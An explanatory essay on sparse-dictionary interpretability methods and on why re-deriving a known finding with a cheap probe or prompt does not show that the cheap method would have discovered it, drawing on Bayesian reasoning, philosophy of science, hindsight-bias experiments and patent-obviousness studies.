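# Hindsight in interpretability research: reproducing a known mechanism versus discovering it unaided

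## What are sparse dictionaries, and what does re-deriving one of their findings involve?

Interpretability researchers study the inner workings of trained neural networks, especially the language models behind chatbots. Since 2023, many of them have used sparse dictionaries, which are large sets of directions that an algorithm learns from a model's internal numbers without being given a list of concepts. The most common kind is the sparse autoencoder, which its users credit with revealing facts about models and datasets that nobody had set out to find. Critics often reply that a much simpler tool finds the same fact, but they have usually shown this after the fact was public. How much such a demonstration proves depends on what the user must supply before using each tool.

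### Activations, directions and latents

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer the model holds a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers for every token, its activations. The obvious unit to study is one position in that list, a neuron, but single neurons make poor units. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Their suggested explanation is superposition: the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, and each concept gets its own combination of neurons, in other words a direction in the space of activations. If that is right, a list of activations x is roughly a weighted sum of directions:

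x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here each d is a direction, each f is the strength of that direction on the current token, and b is a constant. Most of the f are zero because any one passage involves few concepts.

Nobody knows the directions beforehand. A sparse autoencoder, itself a small neural network, learns them in the course of a different task, which is to rebuild activations after passing them through a bottleneck of an unusual sort. Its encoder turns x into a much longer list z, with one entry for each latent, and sets negative entries to zero (the function ReLU). Its decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

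z = ReLU(Ex + e)

x̂ = Dz + d

The columns of the matrix D are the learned directions. Training adjusts E, D, e and d over a great many tokens (8 billion, for the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues) so as to make this loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + |z₃| + …)

The first term grows when the reconstruction is poor, and the second grows when many latents are active. The number λ sets how much accuracy the training gives up for sparsity. A common variant, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the K largest entries of z (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026, *Position*). Transcoders are trained in nearly the same way but reconstruct a later layer's activations from those of an earlier one, and crosscoders learn one dictionary across several layers or models. None of these formulas includes concepts or labels.

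The dictionaries can be very large. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. One latent in the largest dictionary responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. The decomposition was far from complete. The team reports only that the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations, and about 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary never became active in a sample of ten million tokens.

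### From latents to a hypothesis

Millions of latents are too many for people to label by hand, so a language model does it. In automatic labelling, researchers usually show the model some texts on which a latent is strongly active and some on which it is not, and ask what the first group has in common. To check the answer, they can have a model mark other texts for the proposed concept and compare the marks with the latent's activations.

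A latent's label can be wrong even when the latent detects a concept well. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reports a latent that picked out Italian items with an AUC of 0.989. (AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so anyone searching the labels for Italy would have missed it.

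To get from labels to findings, a researcher also needs a question and a way of picking the few latents that bear on it. Peng and colleagues describe a method for texts with an outcome attached, such as news headlines with their click counts. The researcher trains a sparse autoencoder on embeddings of the headlines (lists of numbers that each summarise a whole text), keeps the latents whose activations predict clicks, and labels those latents. Each label becomes a hypothesis of the form "headlines that contain X get more engagement". Anyone can then test the hypothesis without the dictionary, by marking which headlines contain X and measuring the correlation with clicks.

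To answer a question about the model itself, a researcher looks at which latents are active at a particular moment. Peng and colleagues cite work by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic in which a model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggested that the model picks its rhyme in advance. Lindsey and colleagues then confirmed this by intervening on the activations.

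In both cases people still choose the texts, the outcome or behaviour of interest, and how many latents to read. They don't have to supply X.

### The cheap methods

A cheap method is any probe, prompt or data search that works without a trained dictionary.

Take probes first. One of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets consists of athletes' names with a mark for whether the athlete plays basketball: Jimmy Butler gets a 1 and Steve Balboni a 0. To build a probe, they run each name through a language model, record the activations at the last token, and fit a logistic regression, which looks for a direction w such that

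p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x))

comes out near 1 for the basketball players and near 0 for everyone else. A difference-in-means probe skips the fitting. It takes w to be the average activation over the positive examples minus the average over the negative ones, and scores a new text by w·x. Either way the user must have named the concept and sorted some examples by it. The number can be small: Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, used 144 examples per concept.

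A prompt can describe a concept in words, without examples. Wu and colleagues asked a language model to rate how present a given concept was in a passage, from 0 to 2. They also used prompts for steering, which means getting a model to include a chosen concept in its answers. One model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and they put it before the user's request. In a looser kind of prompt, the user gives a model two sets of texts and asks how they differ. The user doesn't have to name a concept, but someone has to decide which sets are worth comparing.

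A data search ranks a large body of text by some score, and a person then reads the top results. For instance, Kantamneni and colleagues took a logistic regression they had trained to tell AI-written from human text, applied it to 2.8 million tokens of the Pile, a public text collection, and found the highest scores on punctuation. The user supplies the collection and something to rank it by, which can be a keyword, a query or, as in this case, a probe for a distinction the user already knows. The user need not know what will rank highest, so a search, like the loose prompt, requires the least prior knowledge of the three.

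Re-deriving a finding means reaching it again with a different method. Suppose a dictionary has led someone to the hypothesis that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks. Peng and colleagues use surprise as an example of a concept that a researcher may know well without knowing that it predicts the outcome. A sceptic could collect surprising and unsurprising headlines and train a probe on them, ask a language model to mark every headline for surprise, or sort the headlines by clicks and read the top few hundred. If the surprising ones do get more clicks, the sceptic has reproduced the finding without using a dictionary. But each method relies on the sceptic already having surprise in mind, whether to choose the probe's training data, write the prompt, or recognise the pattern in the sorted list.

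### The dispute

The case against sparse dictionaries began with tasks where the concept is indisputably known. Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 yes-or-no classification datasets and tested whether dictionaries would help a practitioner who already had five standard types of probe. For each dataset, they used validation data to select the best method, first from the standard probes alone and then with dictionary-based probes included, and compared scores on fresh test data. With ample training data, they selected the dictionary probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding it as an option slightly lowered average performance. Adding it did not help when data was scarce or classes were imbalanced either. In separate direct comparisons, logistic regression did better on average than dictionary probes when labels were corrupted and when test data differed from the training data. One latent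 for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English prompts and 0.64 on test prompts in French.

Kantamneni and colleagues also investigated why an earlier Anthropic study had found a small advantage for dictionary probes. That study pooled each latent's activations over the whole text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which dictionary probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell back to 8.7% once the ordinary probes also had a sensible way to use the whole text, so much of the apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline.

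Wu and colleagues tested both detection and steering on two of Google's Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts for each of four layers. They took the concepts from the automatic labels of a published set of dictionaries. The averages below are for the methods relevant here. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute. A language model assigned the steering scores, which run from 0 to 2.

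| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Sparse autoencoder, latent taken by its automatic label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |

Much of the dictionary's deficit in detection comes from its latents' labels rather than its directions, because it nearly catches up when the latent is chosen using labelled examples. Wu and colleagues also attribute part of the deficit to automatic labelling. Word counts alone reach 0.914, so the vocabulary of the test passages must have revealed their concepts. In steering, however, a prompt scored more than five times as high as the dictionary, and choosing the latent better did not help.

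In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) dispute the steering result. They replaced the latents' automatic labels with human ones. To do this, they ran posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange through Gemma 2, compared each latent's activity with the tags that users had put on the posts, and kept the 50 best matches that passed their filters. They also tuned the steering strength for each latent separately. On several of the site's forums, steering with the relabelled latents worked about as well as the LoRA baseline. Prompting still did better, and they concede that it is hard to match for models that companies have trained to follow prompts.

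The pipeline kept only the best matches, so the result is better evidence that some latents steer well under the right name than that a dictionary can steer towards any chosen concept, and a sceptic might not call it a reversal. The tags were also concepts that people had named in advance, so the repair relied on the kind of input that a dictionary is supposed to do without.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had meanwhile decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, at least for the short term. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) reported on probes for harmful intent in users' requests. An ordinary linear probe reached an AUC of about 0.999 even on kinds of jailbreak (tricks for getting round a model's refusals) that were absent from its training data. Probes on single sparse autoencoder latents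 did worse. Probes on five or more latents came close on familiar data but transferred less well to the new jailbreaks, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The team wrote that these results alone would not have been enough to change its priorities, and that the deciding factors were the accumulated negative results elsewhere and known defects of the dictionaries. It still considered the dictionaries promising for exploratory debugging of puzzling model behaviour.

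The Google DeepMind team kept making dictionaries, and its *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announced a new open collection that December. The technical paper, also titled *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), describes dictionaries for every layer of the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It explains the release by a surge of work that used dictionaries to study how models carry out complex behaviours. But the team's general advice had changed. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with prompting, steering, probing and reading a model's written reasoning, and turning to more complex methods only when those have failed. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025), who leads the team, pointed to a study at Anthropic in which simple steering had proved more effective than complex methods. Starting with the simpler methods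 also means trying them before anyone knows the answer.

Defenders of dictionaries have largely conceded the benchmark results and now argue that dictionaries are useful for discovery, where, as Peng and colleagues put it, concepts are the output of the work and not its input. Critics reply that methods needing little compute recover the discoveries too, including the dataset flaws that latents had revealed. In the discussion under DeepMind's post, Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, partly agreed. Plain semantic search had succeeded in one of his own team's experiments, and he took this as a reason to think that interpretability methods beat simple baselines less often than he had believed. Rajamanoharan replied that dictionaries could still be useful for generating hypotheses, but that it was unclear whether they did this better than methods that don't require a lot of training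 first.

The hindsight asymmetry is that a method that needs few resources, when tried after publication, only has to confirm a finding somebody has already stated, while the dictionary's user had to propose it without knowing what it was. A re-derivation measures how well a method confirms a known finding, but the dispute is about proposing one that isn't yet known.

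## Why does confirming a known finding not show that the method would have found it?

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a flaw in their data while building probes for harmful intent. Their harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets, and one of the latents that best separated the two seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, and every harmful request was an instruction. The team wrote that it was not clear they would ever have noticed this with linear probes alone, unless they had read through the data by hand. In the same post, they also judged that they could plausibly have found such flaws without dictionaries, given more time, because Kantamneni and colleagues had got similar results with simpler methods.

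Both judgements may be right, but the more optimistic one needs an argument. Assigning a probability to each side of the hindsight asymmetry shows what that argument must contain.

### Two probabilities

Take a true finding H, a method, and a fixed budget of tests, hours or money. The confirmation rate C is the probability that the method verifies H once someone has told its user what H is. The raising rate R is the probability that a user who is ignorant of H, and who keeps to the budget, ends up with H on the list of hypotheses:

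C = P(method verifies H | H is true, user knows what H is)

R = P(H gets onto the list within the budget | H is true, user does not know H)

For a method that tests one named candidate at a time, as a probe does, R has two factors:

R = T × C

T is the probability that the ignorant user ever tests H. A data search or an open-ended prompt can bring up a concept that nobody has named, and in those cases T is roughly the probability that signs of H appear in the results and the user notices them. The argument against reading too much into a re-derivation is as follows.

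1. A sceptic who says that a probe would have found H is making a claim about R.
2. In a re-derivation the sceptic already knows H and tests it directly. This sets T to 1, whatever T would have been for an ignorant user.
3. A success is therefore evidence that C is high.
4. With C high, R can still lie anywhere between 0 and C, depending on T.

To get from the demonstration to the claim, the sceptic has to add some evidence about T.

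### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose there are 10,000 candidate hypotheses about a dataset, one of which is true. A searcher can run 200 probe tests, each with 95% power, so a test of the true hypothesis comes out positive 95% of the time. If the searcher is told which hypothesis to test, one test confirms it with 95% probability, which is the confirmation rate. If the searcher has no information about where to start, there is a 2% chance that the true hypothesis is among the 200 tested. The chance of finding it unaided, the raising rate, is then 0.02 × 0.95 = 1.9%, a fiftieth of the confirmation rate.

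Researchers usually have some idea where to look. Suppose the searcher's prior judgement is good: it spreads half of the probability evenly over 400 candidates, and all 200 tests go to these. The chance of raising the finding is now 0.5 × (200/400) × 0.95, or about 24%. That is more than twelve times the chance for a searcher with no idea where to look, but the searcher still misses the finding about three times out of four. A re-derivation would succeed 95% of the time for either searcher, so its success does not help to show how good the searcher's judgement would have been.

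The budget matters as much as the searcher's judgement. The table extends the example to larger budgets and adds the expected number of false alarms, assuming each test of a false hypothesis has a 1% chance of coming out positive. The searcher with good judgement tests the 400 favoured candidates first.

| Probe tests run | Raising rate, no judgement | Raising rate, good judgement | False alarms |
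|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.9% | 24% | 2 |
| 400 | 3.8% | 48% | 4 |
| 2,000 | 19% | 55% | 20 |
| 10,000 | 95% | 95% | 100 |

In the last row the two rates are equal. Tests are getting easier to run, as a sceptic can fairly point out, and someone who can test everything doesn't need to know where to look. That searcher then has to sort one true lead from about a hundred false ones, which is tedious but possible. The more generous assumption is that somebody has already written down 10,000 hypotheses that include the true one, since real searches don't usually start with such a list.

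### Concepts as inputs and concepts as outputs

Peng and colleagues defend dictionaries for tasks where the user has no list of concepts to start from. They classify tasks by whether a concept is an input or an output. It is an input when the user names it first, as in detecting a concept, steering towards it, or making a model unlearn it. It is an output when the user hopes to find it, as in generating hypotheses or tracing how a model reached an answer. On their reading, dictionaries have done worse than simple baselines on the first kind of task and well on the second.

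An unknown concept in their sense can be a familiar one, such as surprise in the headlines example. A searcher who doesn't already know the finding has no reason to test that concept before thousands of other familiar ones. This is a low T in the notation above.

When Lindsey and colleagues traced how a model adds 36 and 59, they found a latent for sums of roughly 40 and roughly 50, and another for a units digit of 5, which combine to give 95. Peng and colleagues say that such mechanisms are hard to predict. Anyone who has read about this one can train a probe for "roughly 40 plus roughly 50", but probably few people would have thought to try that concept otherwise.

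The reasons they offer for the dictionaries' poor benchmark results are consistent with this. A dictionary's reconstruction loses some of the information in the activations, so a probe on the latents has less to work with than a probe on the activations themselves. Prompts steer well because developers have trained models to follow instructions. These advantages of activation probes and prompts help with a concept that the user has already named, but they don't help anyone think of one.

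Peng and colleagues consider it an advantage of dictionaries that anyone can test the resulting hypothesis without the latent. The test catches errors from an unreliable latent, whereas in detection or steering those errors directly affect the result. But if people can check every sound dictionary finding without the dictionary, they can also re-derive it without the dictionary. Both sides should therefore expect re-derivations to succeed, so sceptics cannot use these successes to tell which findings needed a dictionary and which did not.

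Peng and colleagues report that some researchers think the most important problems, such as steering, involve known concepts, so being good at discovery would not justify more work on dictionaries. Peng and colleagues respond by listing open questions in auditing, fairness, medicine and the social sciences where people don't know the relevant concept. They report that others think the division between known and unknown concepts is too strong, because dictionaries may turn out to be useful for known concepts as well. Peng and colleagues largely agree and cite some favourable results, especially on cost.

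A sceptic could hold a third view, accepting the distinction between concepts as inputs and concepts as outputs but thinking that simpler methods can output concepts too. The position paper's main evidence against this view is a comparison by Movva and colleagues, in which hypotheses from a dictionary did better than those from prompts, topic models and other pipelines. Movva is also an author of the position paper. The distinction explains why benchmarks on known concepts don't settle the dispute, but only comparisons like this one can show that dictionaries are better at outputting concepts.

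In the discussion under DeepMind's post, Marks describes a kind of problem that the distinction between confirming and discovering does not cover well. A user may know that a classifier relies on gender but have no labelled examples that separate gender from the trait the classifier should use. The user knows the concept but cannot train an ordinary probe for it, so even the confirmation rate may be low for a probe. Marks expects most of interpretability's value to come from such problems, and perhaps 35% from discovering unanticipated ones. His own test case now looks easier than he thought, because deleting gendered words worked well.

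### What a successful re-derivation is worth

Bayes' rule gives the size of the step that a re-derivation justifies. Call a finding findable if the cheap method's raising rate, at the stated budget, is above some bar, say one half. Write F for "H was findable" and S for "the re-derivation succeeded":

P(F | S) = P(S | F) P(F) / [P(S | F) P(F) + P(S | not F) P(not F)]

Suppose a re-derivation succeeds with probability 0.98 if the finding was findable and 0.90 if it was not. (These numbers are invented too.) The 0.90 is high because whoever knows H no longer faces the obstacle that made it hard to find. Someone who starts with a probability of 0.30 that H was findable should then move to

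0.98 × 0.30 / (0.98 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.70) ≈ 0.32

after a success, and to

0.02 × 0.30 / (0.02 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.70) ≈ 0.08

after a failure. A success multiplies the odds by about 1.09, while a failure divides them by five. The failure carries more information because a method that cannot verify a finding even when its user knows it has little chance of raising that finding for someone who doesn't. Failures are also uncommon, about 8% of attempts on these numbers, and a critic whose re-derivation fails may not bother to write it up. The published record would then consist mostly of the outcome that says least.

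A success is weak evidence only if the 0.90 is about right, and nobody has measured it. If re-derivations worked only half the time for findings the method could not have made unaided, a success would raise the 0.30 to about 0.46, which would be a useful increase. There is some reason to think the true rate is high. Wu and colleagues' linear probes did well on concepts taken from dictionary labels, so naming such a concept is usually enough for a probe to detect it. Detecting a concept isn't the same as verifying a finding about it, but it is most of what verification requires.

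The calculation does not support either camp's starting estimate over the other's. A sceptic who was 80% sure beforehand that a simple search would have turned up the finding is about 81% sure after the re-derivation, and may have had good reasons for the 80%. Under Bayes' rule, the re-derivation adds only slightly to those reasons.

When a simple baseline later matches a dictionary, Marks lowers his estimate of how often interpretability beats baselines. He also concludes that the task was less impressive than it had looked, so success at it validates dictionaries less. Where ordinary probes also identified spurious correlations, he thinks this mostly shifts the credit from dictionaries to another interpretability technique. These lessons are sensible if the baseline performed the same task. But when one person looks for an unknown flaw and another checks for a known one, they are doing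 different tasks, and the lessons apply only to checking.

### Discovery and justification

Philosophers of science have long distinguished finding a result from justifying it. In *Experience and Prediction*, Reichenbach (1938) contrasted the way a thinker finds a theorem with the way he presents it to the public, and introduced the terms "context of discovery" and "context of justification" for the two. On his account, epistemologists build a "rational reconstruction" of thinking, which replaces the steps the thinker actually took with justifiable steps from the same starting point to the same conclusion. He held that differing from the actual thinking is no objection to such a reconstruction.

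A re-derivation is a rational reconstruction in this sense, and often a good one. A probe that performs well on fresh data can be a better reason to believe a finding than a latent with a plausible label. Critics who supply such a probe have improved the finding's justification. They are mistaken only if they then treat their reconstruction as a record of how a search would have gone.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* describes how the distinction kept discovery out of the philosophy of science for decades. Popper held that conceiving a theory neither needs logical analysis nor allows it, and many philosophers left the matter to psychologists and sociologists. But a raising rate is a frequency, so estimating it requires no logic of discovery. One can give the method to people who don't know the answer and count how often they find it. The philosophers who have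 since brought discovery back into their field look for rules that make generating ideas more efficient, which is close to asking for a higher R on the same budget. They do not claim that any procedure guarantees the right hypothesis.

The philosopher Thomas Nickles defended an idea similar to what sceptics of dictionaries seem to have in mind. In *Truth or Consequences?* (1989), he attacked what he called the Central Dogma of confirmation theory, that all empirical support for a claim comes from testing its consequences. He wanted to add generative justification, in which one derives the claim from the data and established results. His earlier paper *Beyond Divorce* (1985) tied justification to "generatability", which concerns whether people could have generated an idea rather than how someone first thought of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this discoverability, and says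 that one shows the claim was discoverable "had the researchers known what is known now".

The condition is harmless for Nickles's purpose, which is to give reasons for believing the claim, but it matters a great deal when comparing methods. A finding is discoverable in Nickles's sense once a critic shows any path to it from the data, even one that relies on later knowledge. The raising rate concerns people who did not have that knowledge. His standard is still stricter than many re-derivations in one respect, because a generative derivation produces the claim at the end, whereas someone who trains a probe for H has to specify H at the start.

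### When a re-derivation does say something about the search

The argument so far assumes that the critic used H, but some recipes don't use it. Kantamneni and colleagues, for example, looked at whatever an existing probe ranked highest in the Pile. DeepMind's team could have done the same with their harmful-intent probe without having thought about question marks. If such a recipe finds the flaw, T is no longer 1 by construction, and the result is direct evidence about the raising rate.

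Bayes' rule then gives a different answer. A generic recipe will seldom reach a finding that was hard to find, so its chance of success might be 0.60 if the finding was findable and 0.05 if not. A success now raises the probability that the finding was findable from 0.30 to about 0.84. It would be wrong to dismiss sceptics' arguments as hindsight when they have a demonstration of this kind.

Success with a generic recipe can still be weaker evidence than it looks. A critic who knows the answer may try several recipes and report the one that worked. With ten independent recipes, each with the success chances just given, the chance that at least one succeeds on an unfindable finding rises from 5% to about 40%, and a success raises the probability that the finding was findable from 0.30 to only about 0.52. A person reading the top passages also sees a pattern more readily after being told that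 there is one. And DeepMind's team did not run the recipe on their data. Smith and colleagues speculate that it would have worked.

An older controversy shows how a method that looks general can contain choices specific to one finding. Between 1978 and 1990, Langley, Simon and colleagues developed BACON, a program that searched tables of numbers for constant relations and was said to rediscover laws of physics. In *Models of Scientific Discovery*, Heeffer examined the program's inputs. For the law of refraction, in which the sines of two angles have a fixed ratio, one version received a table of sines. The developers explained that they had "simply told the system to examine the sines". A later version received the lengths of two sides of a triangle, whose ratio is the sine. For Kepler's third law, which relates the planets' distances to their periods, the first version received data for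 three imaginary planets at distances 1, 4 and 9 with periods 1, 8 and 27. The developers admitted that they had contrived these figures to fit the law exactly.

A later version of BACON did recover Kepler's law from more realistic figures for six planets, so not every success depended on convenient inputs. The refraction case is more damaging, because Heeffer found that Ptolemy's tables, the main authority on refraction for centuries, fit a simple quadratic formula perfectly. A program that could fit such curves and had only the historical data should have settled on that formula, which is the wrong law. So the choice of inputs may well have affected which law the program found, as well as how quickly it found it.

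### Counting the choices

Hindsight therefore comes in degrees, and one can roughly measure it by adding up the information in the choices that the critic made because of the finding. If a searcher who didn't know the finding would have made a given choice with probability p, supplying that choice contributes log₂(1/p) bits. Picking one contrast out of 1,024 equally likely ones supplies 10 bits. Picking one of eight equally likely text collections because the finding was known to show up there adds 3 more. Choices that the searcher would have made anyway, such as running the probe at every layer, add none.

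Eliezer Yudkowsky measures hypotheses this way in his essay *Einstein's Arrogance*, where he argues that people talk too much about the evidence needed to justify a hypothesis and too little about the evidence needed to single it out. With 100 million alternatives, it takes about 27 bits of evidence to single out the right one for attention. A researcher can get those bits just by reading a published finding.

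In the earlier illustration, naming one hypothesis out of 10,000 supplies 13.3 bits. A budget of 200 tests makes up for 7.6 of those bits, since the searcher can be wrong 199 times and still succeed. The remaining 5.6 bits account for the fiftyfold drop in probability from 95% to 1.9%. Good prior judgement makes up for another 3.6 bits, which leaves 2 bits, or a fourfold drop from 95% to 24%.

The count is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it, and in practice nobody has a list of the contrasts a searcher might have considered. One person may think a contrast was one of a thousand, while another thinks it was one of the twenty that any competent researcher would try. Those estimates differ by more than 5 bits. People who know the answer are likely to lean towards the smaller number, a tendency psychologists have studied at length. Still, it is often clear whether a critic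 made no choices of this kind or half a dozen, and listing the choices lets readers supply their own probabilities.

Readers of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out in the comments that a person can also land on a correct hypothesis by luck, and that for every physicist who bet on the right branch of mathematics, dozens may have bet on a wrong one. The same applies to searches with any tool. A method with a raising rate of 20% succeeds on its first attempt one time in five, so one unaided success, by a probe or a dictionary, is rather weak evidence about the rate.

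### Not shown to be findable

Defenders of dictionaries, like their critics, can overreach here if they conclude that a simple method would have missed H just because a re-derivation fails to show that it would have found H. The argument removes a reason to think R was high, but it isn't evidence that R was low. DeepMind's team may well be right that with more time they would have spotted the question marks, perhaps by reading their data.

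The dictionary's own raising rate, the probability that it would lead a user to H, is also unknown. It is roughly the product of three probabilities: that the dictionary contains a latent for H, that the user's way of choosing latents picks it out, and that its label lets the user recognise what it means. The mislabelled Italian latent that Kantamneni and colleagues came across was in the dictionary, but its label would have kept a user from recognising what it meant.

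*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) comes closer to a fair test. It uses "controlled rediscovery", in which researchers train a dictionary on an image model's activations without labels, then check whether it has learned categories that people had marked in the images, such as "person" and "toilet". Training without labels is a real advantage over a probe. But the grading uses the labels to pick the latent that best detects each category, and counts the category as covered if that latent detects it well enough. Picking one latent out of 16,384, for example, supplies 14 bits of information. A high score is therefore good evidence that the dictionary contains the concepts, but weaker evidence that a person browsing it would have noticed them. Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation, another way of decomposing activations without labels, also learned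 "person" and "toilet", which suggests that dictionaries are not the only method that can learn concepts nobody supplied.

To conclude that a dictionary was needed, we would have to show that it raises the finding much more often than the alternatives do on the same budget. In the illustration, a dictionary that raised the finding 30% of the time would have a large advantage over the clueless searcher, at 1.9%, but little over the one with good judgement, at 24%. Re-deriving the finding with the dictionary would look the same whichever searcher was the alternative.

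## What have other fields learned about judging discoveries in hindsight?

A critic who says that a probe would have revealed a flaw anyway is estimating how likely that was before anyone knew of the flaw. Psychologists have measured how badly people make such estimates. Patent courts have to make them whenever someone disputes that an invention was new enough to deserve protection, and computer scientists faced the same difficulty when they tested discovery programs on discoveries that people had already made.

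### Judging an outcome one already knows

The standard experiment comes from the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff. Fischhoff, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975 and reprinted in 2003, gave students short descriptions of events they were unlikely to know, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each description came with four possible outcomes. One group divided 100% among the four without knowing which had happened. Four other groups read the same text with an extra sentence reporting one of the outcomes as the true one, which for three of the groups was false. For the Gurkha campaign, the English-speaking students gave these averages:

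| Outcome | Judged probability, no outcome reported | Judged probability among those told it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The right-hand column adds up to about 171% because the same passage seemed to its readers to support whichever ending they believed had happened. Across six versions of the experiment, using four events, readers who were told that an outcome had happened judged it more probable in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Hearing that an outcome had happened roughly doubled its judged odds, and the increase was larger for outcomes that had looked improbable.

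Some of that rise could be sensible, since Fischhoff granted that people may learn from an outcome. They could learn something about mountain warfare, for example, from news of a Gurkha victory. But when he told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it, they still rated the reported outcomes 9.2 points too high. When he asked 94 others to guess the answers of students who had not been told, the excess was 8.7 points. Neither figure was significantly below the original 10.8-point rise. These two tasks are close to what a critic does in saying "I would have tried that" or "any competent team would have tried that".

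The students also rated how relevant each fact in the passage was, on a seven-point scale. One fact, that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", scored 4.28 among students who knew no outcome, 5.78 among those told of a British victory and 4.11 among those told of a Gurkha one. Knowing the flaw in advance may similarly change how relevant a critic finds a probe's top-ranked passages. Fischhoff compares this kind of reasoning to solving a maze backwards, which hides the places where someone starting at the entrance would have got lost.

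The replication record is good but not perfect. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the experiment on ignoring a known outcome with 890 participants and found an effect of d = 0.60, meaning the groups' averages were 0.6 standard deviations apart. FORRT's public atlas of replications lists this success and two failures, by Pinto (2024) and by Seda and colleagues (2025), in its entry on the study, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. Two failures probably don't overturn a literature so large that a meta-analysis had covered more than 120 studies by 1991, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact size of the effect.

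The size of hindsight bias may also depend on the question. In *Hindsight bias in insight and mathematical problem solving*, Ash and Wiley had people rate their own chance of solving a problem within a time limit. They argue that such ratings go wrong by a different mechanism from judgements about a situation. A critic who asks "Would I have found it?" is also judging their own chance of solving a problem, so the doubling of the odds in Fischhoff's data is at best a rough guide to how far off the critic's estimate is likely to be.

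If that estimate is roughly right, hindsight bias is a smaller error than one might expect. When a critic's choices are counted in bits, doubling a small probability amounts to one bit, while naming one hypothesis out of 10,000 supplies more than 13. A critic could correct perfectly for hindsight bias and still not have measured the raising rate.

### Results and inventions that look obvious afterwards

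*Hindsight Devalues Science*, another essay by Yudkowsky, quotes the magazine editor Cullen Murphy's complaint that social scientists discover every day that people behave pretty much as you'd expect. Slovic and Fischhoff addressed this kind of complaint in *On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises* (1977). They point out that an observer who calls a result predictable is claiming that the study was unnecessary.

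In one study of hindsight, participants read descriptions of experiments with two possible results. Some learned the result of a first trial, while others only imagined each result in turn, and both groups estimated how often further trials would repeat it. Those told a result expected it to recur more reliably. The effect shrank but did not disappear when participants had to think about how they would have explained the opposite result. In a replication of the basic effect with 608 participants, Chen and colleagues found d = 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

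Inventions are closer to dictionaries, because somebody has to come up with them. Gregory Mandel, a law professor, tested how people judge them in *Patently Non-Obvious* (2006). He gave mock jurors about a page on a technical problem and the existing technology, based on patents that had gone to court. In one scenario, an inventor wanted to teach baseball pitching without individual coaching, and the patented answer was a ball with the finger positions marked on it. In another, the answer was a fishing lure with salt in the plastic. Half of the jurors judged obviousness without seeing the answer, and the other half saw it first.

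Lunney and Johnson (2012), in *Not So Obvious After All*, doubted that the difference showed a bias, and ran their own survey about a cheap toothbrush that would clean as well as floss and an ultrasonic brush do. The figures below are the shares of respondents who called the solution obvious. The pooled baseball figures and the lower lure figure come from Mandel's *A Nonobvious Comparison* (2016), and the others come from Lunney and Johnson.

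| Scenario | Solution not shown | Solution shown |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball, first study | 24% | 76% |
| Baseball, pooled with a repeat | 34% | 71% |
| Fishing lure | 23% | 54% or 59% |
| Toothbrush | 48% | 70% |

Lunney and Johnson's most useful objection is that Mandel asked the two groups different questions. He asked the uninformed group whether *a* solution would have been obvious, and the informed group whether *this* solution was. It is easy to make the same mistake about dictionaries. Reading the data would have been more likely to reveal some flaw than to reveal specifically that only the harmless set contained questions.

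Lunney and Johnson showed a third group of respondents four candidate toothbrushes and told them that inventors had developed only one, but not which. In this group, 38% called the real one obvious, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 48% among respondents who had seen no solution. A fourth group first wrote down their own ideas, and 58% of them called the real one obvious. Lunney and Johnson read the 58% as a sign that seeing the solution makes up for a layperson's lack of skill, so that hindsight corrects the judgement instead of distorting it.

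That reading relies heavily on one figure. With about fifty people in the group, the 58% does not differ significantly from 70%, but it is about midway between 70% and 48%. The underlying argument is sounder. We can't call a difference a bias without knowing the true value, and an obviousness survey has none. A skilled engineer might well have thought of the toothbrush sooner than the uninformed students supposed.

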